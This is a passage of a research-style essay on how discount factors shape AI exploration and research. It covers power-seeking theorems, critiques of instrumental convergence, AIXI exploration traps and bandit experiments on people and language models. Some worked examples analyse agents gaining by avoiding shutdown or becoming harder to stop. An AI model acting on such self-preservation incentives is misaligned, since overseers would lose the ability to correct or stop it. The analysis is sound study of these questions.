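The first two answers usually combine into one discount factor, and the next three determine g. The last can overturn favourable answers to all the others. A longer horizon makes the loss from a failure small compared with the possible gain if the failure only wastes time, but it increases the loss as much as the gain if the failure is permanent.

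Delaying a whole project doesn't change whether an agent with a constant γ would choose it, because the delay discounts what the agent spends and what it gains by the same factor. Bostrom uses this point to answer the suggestion that discounting would eventually stop an agent from expanding into space. Resources gained in the distant future are worth little to the agent today, but so are the resources it would later spend on probes to collect them. Similarly, an agent that rejects the ten-period project now would also reject a plan to start it in a century, unless it expected its circumstances to change.

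### Three agents and one project

The first agent has γ = 0.9 and no risk of being stopped. Its test value is 1.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.63, which is below 1, so it declines.

The second has γ = 0.999 but faces a 10 per cent chance of shutdown in each period. Its combined factor is 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.899. This gives a test value of 0.62, so it declines too. It would accept if the chance of shutdown in each period were below about 5.6 per cent.

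The third agent doesn't discount but has a deadline T periods away. The fallback would bring it T in total. The project would bring nothing for ten periods and then an average of 1.8 in each of the remaining T − 10. The agent should accept the project if 1.8(T − 10) is more than T, which requires a deadline at least 23 periods away. With 23 periods left the project is worth 23.4, but with 22 left it is worth 21.6, which is less than the fallback. Such an agent would therefore do any research early, while there is enough time left to benefit from it.

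The first two agents make the same choice here, but they would behave differently if they could affect the risk of shutdown. The second agent's fallback is worth about 10 with the risk and 1,000 without it, whereas getting the better method immediately and for free would raise the total only to about 50. This agent therefore has far more to gain from becoming harder to stop than from research, and once it had halved the risk to 5 per cent, it would also start the project. The first agent does not face this risk, so it would gain nothing from becoming harder to stop, and it would remain just as impatient. The combined discount factor alone is not enough to predict this difference.

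### The discount factor in training

Developers also use a discount factor when they train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes to collect more of them. This γ sets how much credit the training algorithm gives an action for later rewards. The finished system may discount the future differently.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) draws on a distinction between what training rewards (external optimization) and what the trained system pursues (internal optimization). A system can do well on a simple reward through a complicated internal structure, and some researchers doubt that trained systems will pursue any single quantity.

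A small example shows why the two discount factors can differ. Suppose developers train a system at γ = 0.9 on a task with a fallback that pays 0.5 per period and a new method that has a one-in-ten chance of paying 1 per period forever. Trying the method is best for every γ above 8/9, so success on this task cannot distinguish a system whose goals discount at 0.9 from one whose goals discount at 0.999. Yet only the second would accept the ten-period project.

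The length of a period may also change. If each training step is one second of a video game, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of under two minutes. We can't tell from that figure how the system would treat a project that takes months.

For some systems, the time preference may come mostly from the user. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes language agents, in which a person states an objective in ordinary words and a language model plans how to achieve it. If the user asks such an agent for an answer by Friday, the request sets a deadline that is independent of any discount factor γ from training.

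There is little evidence on whether an AI system keeps the discount factor γ used in its training. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured in 2022 that training an advanced system on different rewards would give it different internal goals. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they had proved. The conjecture is about rewards, and neither side tested what happens to time preference. A developer's choice of γ is therefore weak evidence about whether the system would invest in research, and it is better to measure how the system's choices change with the delay and the stakes.

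### What γ does in the power-seeking theorems

The best-known attempt to prove a version of instrumental convergence depends heavily on γ. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define its power in a state as the suitably discounted reward per period it could obtain from the next period on by acting optimally, averaged over many possible assignments of rewards to states.

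If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two rewards. Neither figure depends on γ. But if the agent can visit the second state only every other period, the first state's power falls from 0.67 at γ = 0 to 0.58 at γ = 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next period, so having to leave again doesn't reduce the state's power.

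Turner and colleagues then ask which choices are optimal for most rewards. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards. A choice tends to be optimal if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

Some of their results hold at every γ, but only if the futures available to the agent after one choice include a period-by-period copy of those available after the other. Research that takes time will usually not meet this condition, because a future that begins with ten periods of development cannot match one in which the agent settles down at once.

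The broader results are for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future and a finite delay doesn't lower that average. Only the states where the agent can end up matter, and agents tend to head for the larger set of them. Since shutdown is a single state with no exit, most rewards make it optimal to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

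Lowering γ below 1 can sharply reduce how often research is the better choice. Suppose an agent can settle in its present state or spend ten periods without reward to reach a laboratory, where it can choose among four other states and stay in the best. All five rewards are random draws between 0 and 1. The laboratory is the better choice in a share γ¹⁰ × 4/5 of cases, which is 80 per cent at γ = 1, 72 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 28 per cent at γ = 0.9. It is the better choice in most cases only if γ is above about 0.954.

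Turner and colleagues proved that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left open whether such actions are also optimal for most rewards near γ = 1. They also conjectured that agents with γ ≈ 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Even at γ = 1, the optimal action isn't always the one that gains the most power. In one example, the first of two actions leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to one with 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that impatient agents may tend to gather short-term power and patient ones long-term power. It also proves that at γ = 1 an agent that can stay where it is maximizes its power by doing so, since waiting loses no options. An agent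 can therefore count as power-seeking in this sense without doing any research.

### Agents that must learn what kind of world they are in

In a bandit problem, the agent knows what its arms are and that using one does not change the others. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment. It gives every such program a prior probability, higher for simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI explores only where it expects to benefit, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

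Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that the proof relies on AIXI at some point ceasing to explore. This is incomplete learning again, with every computable environment in place of a few uncertain arms. A bad prior can make the problem worse. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some priors would keep AIXI on an inferior course of action forever, as long as the rewards from that course were not too low. Adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, reduces the problem.

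Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how exploration ends in a small example with γ = 0.9. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 that date never comes. The chance that it already pays in period 0 is 1/4, so the agent should try it at once, which gives an average discounted reward of 0.5875 per period, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries it in period 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is only 1/103. Another try would then bring at most 0.455 per period on average, so the agent never tries it again.

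The same calculation works for other discount factors. After a failure in period t, the chance that the action will ever succeed is 1/(t+3), and an agent with an effective horizon of H periods tries again only if that chance is above 1/(H+1). It therefore gives up after any failure later than about period H. An agent with γ = 0.999 would keep trying occasionally for about 1,000 periods and then stop.

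Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected discounted reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time. They proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting. Such an agent would have to stop making long runs of apparently bad choices, but in some environments only such a run leads to the best reward.

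Whether an agent can meet the weak standard depends on the discounting. With a constant γ, some agent meets it, but no deterministic program can carry out that agent's rule, because an environment could run the same program, predict each choice, and reward the opposite one. If the weight of period k is 1/(k(k+1)), no agent meets the weak standard. An agent of age t then gives half the remaining weight to the next t periods, so its horizon grows in proportion to its age. To find rewards that take a horizon's worth of effort to unlock, it must keep spending a fixed share of its life exploring, so its average loss does not approach zero. With a constant γ, the horizon stays the same, and the agent can make these efforts less and less often.

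In the bandit problems, an agent with a longer horizon was less likely to miss a better arm. But when the environment can be anything computable, a horizon that keeps growing can make reliable learning impossible.

### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

Lattimore and Hutter point out that both standards measure an agent against the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has entered a "hell" state with no exit counts as optimal. Regret is stricter because it includes losses from the start, but its guarantees fail where harm is irreversible.

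Cohen and colleagues proved that the weakness is serious. By then researchers had found an agent, called Inq, that meets even the strong standard under a constant γ. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's proof, because Inq chooses partly at random. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every agent that meets the strong standard, and it assumes that the real environment offers no "heaven", that is, no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. The proof has three steps:

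1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever.
2. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility. So it tries everything again and again, without end, whenever the opportunity keeps coming up.
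3. If some course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1−ε)^n, which shrinks to zero. With ε = 1 per cent, it is 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

The agent therefore either ends up destroyed or loses all opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that acts freely in the real world normally has ways to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that meet only the weak standard.

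One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something valuable. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually jump to find out.

The theorem does not predict how agents that simply maximize expected discounted reward will behave. AIXI, one such agent, is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. An agent that knows a trial could be fatal would weigh that risk as in the sixth question. The greater danger comes from an agent whose prior gives the trap too low a probability, or from a developer who builds in a fixed amount of exploration because it guarantees learning in environments where nothing is irreversible.

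Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero, provided its effective horizon stays bounded. Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and the proof does not show that it will find methods the mentor would never try.

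### Does research serve most goals?

Gallow's main objection to Bostrom is that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow does not try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, the better method in the ten-period project would be worth having at any γ, but an agent with γ = 0.9 should not try to develop it.

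According to Gallow, the common reply that research would have little downside for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires, because a downside is something the agent does not want. The milk-delivering agent might do the research very quickly and still want to avoid even that short delay.

To test the thesis, Gallow draws the agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asks whether some choices are more likely than others. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards technology, resources or greater intelligence. Two of these biases conflict for research, because an uncertain project leaves more to chance than the fallback does, but success would add an option.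 Gallow's results therefore do not predict what an agent with unknown goals would do.

One can object that AI systems do not get their desires at random. Gallow concedes that training a system for a task may well make it want to do that task. A system trained to do research could then value research for its own sake, and its behaviour would not depend on instrumental convergence or on whether the research paid off.

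Thorstad objects to power-seeking theorems that assume little about designers, arguing that people will choose the goals of real systems, so it matters little what most possible rewards would favour. Turner and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument.

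Thorstad also objects to counting options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that going there is optimal under most reward functions. Either agents would go, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would see that the states are all much alike, which makes counting states a poor guide to behaviour. The objection also applies to research, because a project that produces a thousand trivial variants of one method adds a thousand options but almost no value.

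But Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, which is much stronger than Bostrom's remark about technology. Thorstad wants money but would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. An agent could likewise do a good deal of research and still refuse any project that harmed people. So one can doubt that AI agents would cause a catastrophe and still expect them to make ordinary investments in better methods.

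Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis against both critics. The paper represents each situation facing an expected-utility maximizer as a decision tree and compares the results the agent could bring about from different points in the tree. A point that allows everything another allows, and more, is at least as good for every goal. Free research that leaves the fallback intact puts the agent at such a point, which is why information never has negative value in Bostrom's model. Research that takes ten periods does not, because the agent loses the fallback's income from those periods. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that holds across goals can rank all of an agent's options, and concludes that convergence may be of limited use for prediction.

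Tarsney expects it to be more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The ten-period project shows why a large enough payoff can outweigh impatience. At γ = 0.9, the agent declines a one-in-five chance of a method five times as good as its fallback, but it should accept if the method is more than 10.3 times as good. At γ = 0.5, the method would have to be about 5,100 times as good. Whether a method can be that much better depends on the agent's goal as well as the technology. If the fallback already achieves a tenth of everything the agent could want, no method can be more than ten times as good, and the agent with γ = 0.9 should still decline.

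## Testing whether AI systems explore as the theory prescribes

To predict whether an AI system would invest in research, an outsider needs to know how far ahead the system looks. A bandit task can test this. If the task states the odds and the horizon, every step has a best choice, and an experimenter can check whether the system explores more when it has longer to benefit from what it learns. Many experiments on language models leave out the horizon, so they measure how much a model explores but not whether that is the right amount.

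### Setting up the test

A fair test has five steps:

1. State the horizon, either as a fixed number of rounds or as a constant chance h of stopping after each round. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, point out that a constant chance keeps the expected number of future choices the same throughout. The task then has γ = 1−h, and the Gittins index gives the best choice.
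2. State the prior. Otherwise the subject makes up its own, and the experimenter can't calculate what it should do.
3. Calculate the best choice for every possible record of results.
4. Change only the horizon, and see whether exploring changes as calculated.
5. Repeat the test with different wording, and with the names and order of the options swapped.

Hudja and Woods describe a common task with a safe machine, which always pays the same amount, and a risky one. The risky machine is either good and sometimes pays a larger amount, or bad and never pays. Suppose the safe machine pays 1, the risky one is good with probability 1/2, and a good one pays 5 on 30 per cent of plays. The same calculation as in the doctoral student's problem then gives the best plan.

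| Chance of stopping | γ | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | Never try the risky machine |
| 10 per cent | 0.9 | Try it, and quit after two blank plays |
| 2 per cent | 0.98 | Try it, and quit after six blank plays |

The experimenter can put any record of results in a prompt and ask the language model for its next choice, so they don't have to wait for blank plays to occur.

A system that quits after two blanks when the chance of stopping is 2 per cent is choosing as if γ were between 0.86 and 0.91. It may be impatient or bad at the calculation, and its choices in the other conditions help to distinguish these explanations. If it applies its own discount factor on top of the task's, that factor must be between 0.88 and 0.93, and the system should quit after a single blank when the chance of stopping is 10 per cent. If it quits after two blanks in both conditions, it is ignoring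 the horizon, and its choices are not evidence about its patience.

Some choices test a system's skill regardless of its patience. Suppose a system starts with the same uniform prior for two coins, and the first toss of one coin fails. That coin now looks worse, so the system should try the other at every γ, including zero. Impatience therefore can't explain tossing the same coin again, and a system that does so is failing to learn from the result.

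### Seeking information or choosing at random

An agent can choose a less familiar arm to gain information, which psychologists call directed exploration, or because its choices are erratic, which they call random exploration. The two are hard to separate in ordinary play because people mostly stop choosing an arm that has given poor rewards, so the less familiar arm also tends to look worse.

The Horizon Task gets around this by dictating the player's first four choices. Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced it in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Each game has two slot machines with different average payoffs. In some games the player must use one machine once and the other three times, and in others each machine twice. The player then makes either one free choice or six. The main analysis uses only the first free choice, because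 up to that point the experimenter has controlled what the player knows.

When the player has seen one machine once and the other three times, choosing the less familiar one suggests information seeking. When the player has seen both equally often, neither offers more information, so choosing the one with the lower average suggests randomness. The experimenter measures each kind of exploring by how much more often it occurs when the player has six free choices than when the player has one. With only one choice left, new information is of no use, so any preference for the unfamiliar machine must have some other cause, such as a taste for risk.

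Wilson and colleagues found that both kinds of exploration increased with the longer horizon. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, confirmed this in pooled data from 1,392 people and asked whether the apparent randomness was a pattern too complicated for the usual model. They trained several kinds of neural network to predict the choices. Without information about who was playing, the networks predicted 81 per cent of choices correctly when one choice remained and 73 per cent when six did, almost the same as the usual model. Adding the player's identity improved the predictions, but accuracy was still about six percentage points lower with six choices remaining than with one. Within the longer games, choices became more predictable as the end approached.

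So people choose more randomly when exploring is more valuable. The optimal rule always picks the arm with the highest index and uses chance only to break ties. Thompson sampling shows that randomness can still be a useful substitute that takes less computation than the index. But a test that counts only how often a system leaves the best-looking arm can't distinguish information seeking from noise.

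### How well people follow the theory

Banks, Olson and Porter's *An Experimental Analysis of the Two-Armed Bandit Program* (1997) reports the earliest of these experiments to compare horizons. It used two tasks for which theory makes opposite predictions. In one, the player should always choose the arm with the higher expected immediate payoff. In the other, which has a single uncertain arm, the player should never choose by immediate payoff alone. People's behaviour differed between the tasks in the predicted direction, although many changed their standards during the task when they should have kept them constant.

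In their survey, Hudja and Woods report that Banks and colleagues found no effect of the discount rate on exploring, but they advise caution because the design made it hard to see exactly when a person would have given up. Hudja and Woods dealt with this problem by letting people choose almost continuously between a safe and a risky option. In *Exploration versus exploitation* (Hudja and Woods, 2024), they report that people responded to the discount factor in the predicted direction but typically explored less than they should have. The shortfall was consistent with mistaken beliefs about exploring, and neither dislike of risk nor the random ending seemed to explain it.

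With several uncertain arms, people instead leave the best-looking one too often. *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, also by Hudja and Woods, reports an experiment with 215 people who knew that every arm's success rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When two arms had the same expected payoff, the best choice was the less tested one, except in the last round of a fixed-length game. In games with two arms, people chose it less than 20 per cent of the time unless they had just used it. So they explored a lot but did not seek the most useful information. A strong tendency to repeat the last choice explained their behaviour better than the optimal rule did.

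*Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001), a doctoral thesis, shows why underexploring is weak evidence of impatience. In the thesis, people valued uncertain arms below their true Gittins indices but offered too much for information about the same arms. Impatience would lower both the valuations and the offers. The thesis suggests that people dislike not knowing the odds, which would make them avoid an unknown arm and also pay to learn its odds.

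In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether impatient people explore less. They gave 82 students the Horizon Task and a questionnaire with 27 choices, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. Students who discounted more steeply showed less directed exploration (a correlation of −0.30), but discounting had practically no correlation with random exploration (0.04).

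The details of the first result don't fit the theory, although the overall result does. If impatience reduced exploring, impatient students should have chosen the less familiar machine less often in the games with six choices, and no more or less often in the games with one. Instead, steeper discounting had no relation to choosing that machine when six choices remained (−0.01), and was associated with choosing it more often when only one did (0.35). Directed exploration is the difference between the two conditions, so it came out lower for impatient students. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people may also like risk, which would make them more likely to choose the less familiar machine in both conditions, but they did not measure risk preference.

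The time scales don't match either. The steepest discounter in the sample had a hyperbolic rate of about 0.25 per day, at which a payoff one minute away keeps 99.98 per cent of its weight. Taken literally, the theory predicts that all 82 students would explore alike in a game that lasts about a minute. Any correlation between discounting and exploring would have to come from a more general trait, and the evidence on such traits is mixed. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports a link between impulsivity and one kind of exploring, while *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports no link between personality and another kind.

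### Language models that settle too early

In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tried 32 ways of presenting a bandit task to language models. According to *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026), only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it was asked to reason step by step and given a ready-made summary of each arm's record instead of the raw list of results. The need for a summary suggests that part of the difficulty was keeping count of the results.

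Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect how well models explore. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 to maximize their total reward, either "by pulling" the arm most likely to succeed or "by finding out" which arm that was. With the first wording, models often committed early to an inferior arm. The second wording greatly improved exploration, and GPT-4 did best. With two arms, GPT-4 was competitive with standard bandit methods when the success rates differed by at least 0.4 but struggled when they differed by 0.2.

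The second wording also changes the goal to finding the best arm, which an impatient agent might have good reason not to pursue. An experimenter who used only one wording might conclude that the models were short-sighted if it was the first, or that they explored well if it was the second. Neither wording specifies how long the task lasts.

More recent models also settle early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model pass arithmetic questions to one of two others, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. Each run had 50 rounds, and before each round the model was shown how often it had used each partner and how successful that partner had been. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs. In most runs, the model chose the same partner almost every time, settling on it within the first few rounds, and in many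 runs it was the worse one. An upper-confidence-bound rule chose the better partner most of the time and continued to try the other.

Settling on the worse partner isn't always a mistake in a task this short. Even if an agent gave each partner 25 questions, the worse one would have the better record about one time in five. The choice also makes little difference here, since an agent that used the worse partner for the whole run would get only five fewer correct answers on average than one that always used the better partner. How soon the models committed to one partner is a stronger sign of a problem.

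In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (March 2026), Wang, Ward and Zhang described similar habits in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition, choosing between Planet X and Planet Y for gold coins. When each planet yielded coins 25 per cent of the time, the models, on their least random output settings, made at least 80 per cent of their visits to one planet in 90 to 97 per cent of games. People in an earlier study had divided their visits about equally with the same odds. The models nearly always started with X, and an early find there was often enough to keep them there.

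When X yielded a find 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent, the models soon settled on X and rarely checked Y again. Wang and colleagues count this as rigidity too, but it was probably not a mistake. Always choosing X would bring 75 finds on average, and with their best settings the three models averaged between 72.7 and 74.2. Under the index rule at γ = 0.9, an agent that has had three successes and one failure on X and has never tried Y should stay with X. A more patient agent would check Y sooner. The sample prompt doesn't give the number of rounds, so we can't tell how patient the models should have been.

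Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices and found low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.33, and almost no randomness in choosing. A low rate can be correct, because an agent that starts from a uniform prior and updates correctly moves its estimate a third of the way towards the first result but only a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. Nearly all the estimates of randomness lie at the limit that Wang and colleagues set in advance, so they show that the models chose very predictably but not exactly how predictably.

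The first planet visited makes a better test. It gives no reward three times out of four, and a model that treats the two planets alike should then switch to the other one, however steeply it discounts future rewards. An average over all failures hides this, because later in a game it is often right to stay after a failure.

Models also differ in when they end a search. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark in which language models explore unfamiliar environments such as a simulated genetics laboratory, some models submitted their answers too early and others too late. The benchmark therefore tests models in two settings, one with a fixed number of steps and one in which they choose when to stop. Comparing results from the two settings can show whether a model that stopped early would have done better by continuing. It would not show why the model stopped, unless the instructions also stated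 the penalty for each further step.

GPT-5, the newest model in these experiments, came out in August 2025. Poor calculation could explain much of what the experimenters saw, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far better at calculations and long tasks, so the results may not hold for them.

### Training can make a model greedier

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit tasks, either by fine-tuning them on 32,000 worked examples of an upper-confidence-bound rule or by reinforcement learning, with rewards based either on the arms' payoffs or on making the same choice as that rule. Training games had 50 rounds, and test games had 300. The table shows results for the larger model with five arms. The last column counts the games in which the model never chose the best arm again after round 50.

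| Method | Average payoff, first 50 rounds | Average payoff, 300 rounds | Games that lost the best arm (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the best average so far | 0.91 | 1.01 | 16 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.91 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Model before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 4 |
| Rewarded for payoffs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Rewarded for copying the rule | 0.92 | 1.05 | 5 |

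Training greatly raised the average payoff, but the trained models sometimes permanently stopped using the best arm, which the untrained model never did. The counts are small, and the difference between two games and five could be luck. The models' explanations give firmer evidence. In the model rewarded for copying the rule, 98 per cent of explanations described using a formula like the correct one, but with an uncertainty bonus that depended only on how often the model had used that arm. Under the correct rule, an arm used three times has a bonus of 0.50 after 20 rounds and 0.69 after 300, so the agent eventually returns to it. Under the altered rule, the bonus stays at 0.34 until the agent uses the arm again.

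Chen and colleagues attribute the change to training data in which exploring is rare, so a model can easily match the rule most of the time by choosing the option with the best average. The length of the training games may also have played a part. Over 50 rounds, the length used in training, always choosing the best average did as well on average as the upper-confidence-bound rule. The sample prompt doesn't state the number of rounds, so a model couldn't learn from it that the test games were six times as long. A model can therefore carry over a habit that suited its training horizon without having any preference about time.

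### Better prompts and more randomness

Choi and colleagues tried simply instructing models to balance exploring and exploiting. They gave the models the same information that a bandit algorithm used to choose partners, but the models often did worse than if they had chosen at random. This fits poorly with impatience as the explanation, since the models had been told what to do.

Another common approach is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Gurjar and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They ran each test 20 times, with 500 rounds per run. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the model's regret was 90 successes, and in 90 per cent of runs it never used the best arm in the second half. At 1.5, regret fell to 35 and no run had that failure.

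Always choosing the arm with the best average gave a regret of only 49. At low temperatures the model did much worse than this strategy, which makes no attempt to explore, and this again suggests that the model lacked skill. Random output helped because it sometimes interrupted a bad pattern of choices, but it did not make the model better at judging which arm was worth trying.

Randomness mostly hurts a model that already does well. In Wang and colleagues' task with a clearly better planet, Gemini-2.5 averaged 74 finds at temperature 0 and 50 at temperature 2. At temperature 2, it chose the better planet only 65 per cent of the time. It also left a planet after nearly a third of its successes, which no index rule would prescribe.

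Gurjar and colleagues' method, DORA Explorer, prompts the model to list possible actions and scores each one by how confidently and evenly the model generates it. It then picks an action at random, favoring high scores more strongly as the run goes on. Regret fell to 29, compared with 26 for Thompson sampling and 18 for an upper-confidence-bound rule. In the bandit test, however, the designers used the total number of rounds to set how quickly this preference grows. The improvement therefore shows that the combined system explores well, but it is not evidence that the model looks further ahead.

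A system can lose reward by failing to find good options or by failing to use the ones it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these losses by comparing what the system earned with the most it could have earned from what it had discovered. If the best available option is worth 0.8, the best one the system found is worth 0.6, and it earned 0.5, then 0.2 of the loss comes from failing to find the best option and 0.1 from using its discoveries badly. Only the first part could be a sign of impatience, though that part could also come from searching in the wrong places.

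### Asking models about their time preferences

A more direct approach is to ask a model to choose between payoffs at different dates. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave models choices between money now and larger sums later, and GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. A model whose behaviour followed these answers might keep putting off research it had planned.

There is little reason to assume that a language model's exploring would match its answers to questions about money now or later. The model has no obvious use for money, and it was trained on many human answers to such questions, so it may be reproducing what people tend to say. Even among people, answers to a money questionnaire predicted exploring only weakly and in the wrong condition. No experiment seems to have measured both the answers and the exploring in the same language models. A useful experiment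 would present both choices in the same terms. For example, it could offer the model points in this round or more points ten rounds later, and then offer it an untried coin in the same game. If its answers to the first choice implied γ = 0.75, the model should refuse the coin when the fallback yields 0.65, and if they implied γ = 0.9, it should accept.

Testing this with the Horizon Task also requires care. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives the task to Centaur, a language model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, and scores it partly on how well it predicts what people chose. A model could predict those choices perfectly and still explore quite differently when making its own choices.

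### Research systems with a built-in bandit rule

Some automated research systems use an explicit rule to decide when to explore. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) improves computer programs by asking language models to propose changes. It treats the models as arms and uses a rule based on UCB1 to favour those whose proposals have led to improvements, while still trying the others. AB-MCTS, from *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), uses Thompson sampling to decide whether to generate a fresh answer to a problem or refine an existing one. Choi and colleagues' remedy for early lock-in similarly predicts how useful each partner would be and adds a bonus for uncertainty, multiplied by a number that the designers choose.

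With such a rule, a system may explore steadily even if the language model inside it would have settled on one option immediately. The system tries more alternatives when the bonus is raised, without any change in the model or in any preferences it might have. An observer trying to infer the system's discount factor from its choices would therefore be measuring the bonus setting.

The rules' guarantees may not carry over either. The proofs for UCB1 assume that each arm's average reward stays the same, but improvements to a program become harder to find as it gets better, so a language model's past success overstates its future success. Instead of relying on the guarantees, the designers can test the complete system on problems of different lengths, state the budget, and compare the results with those from other settings of the bonus.
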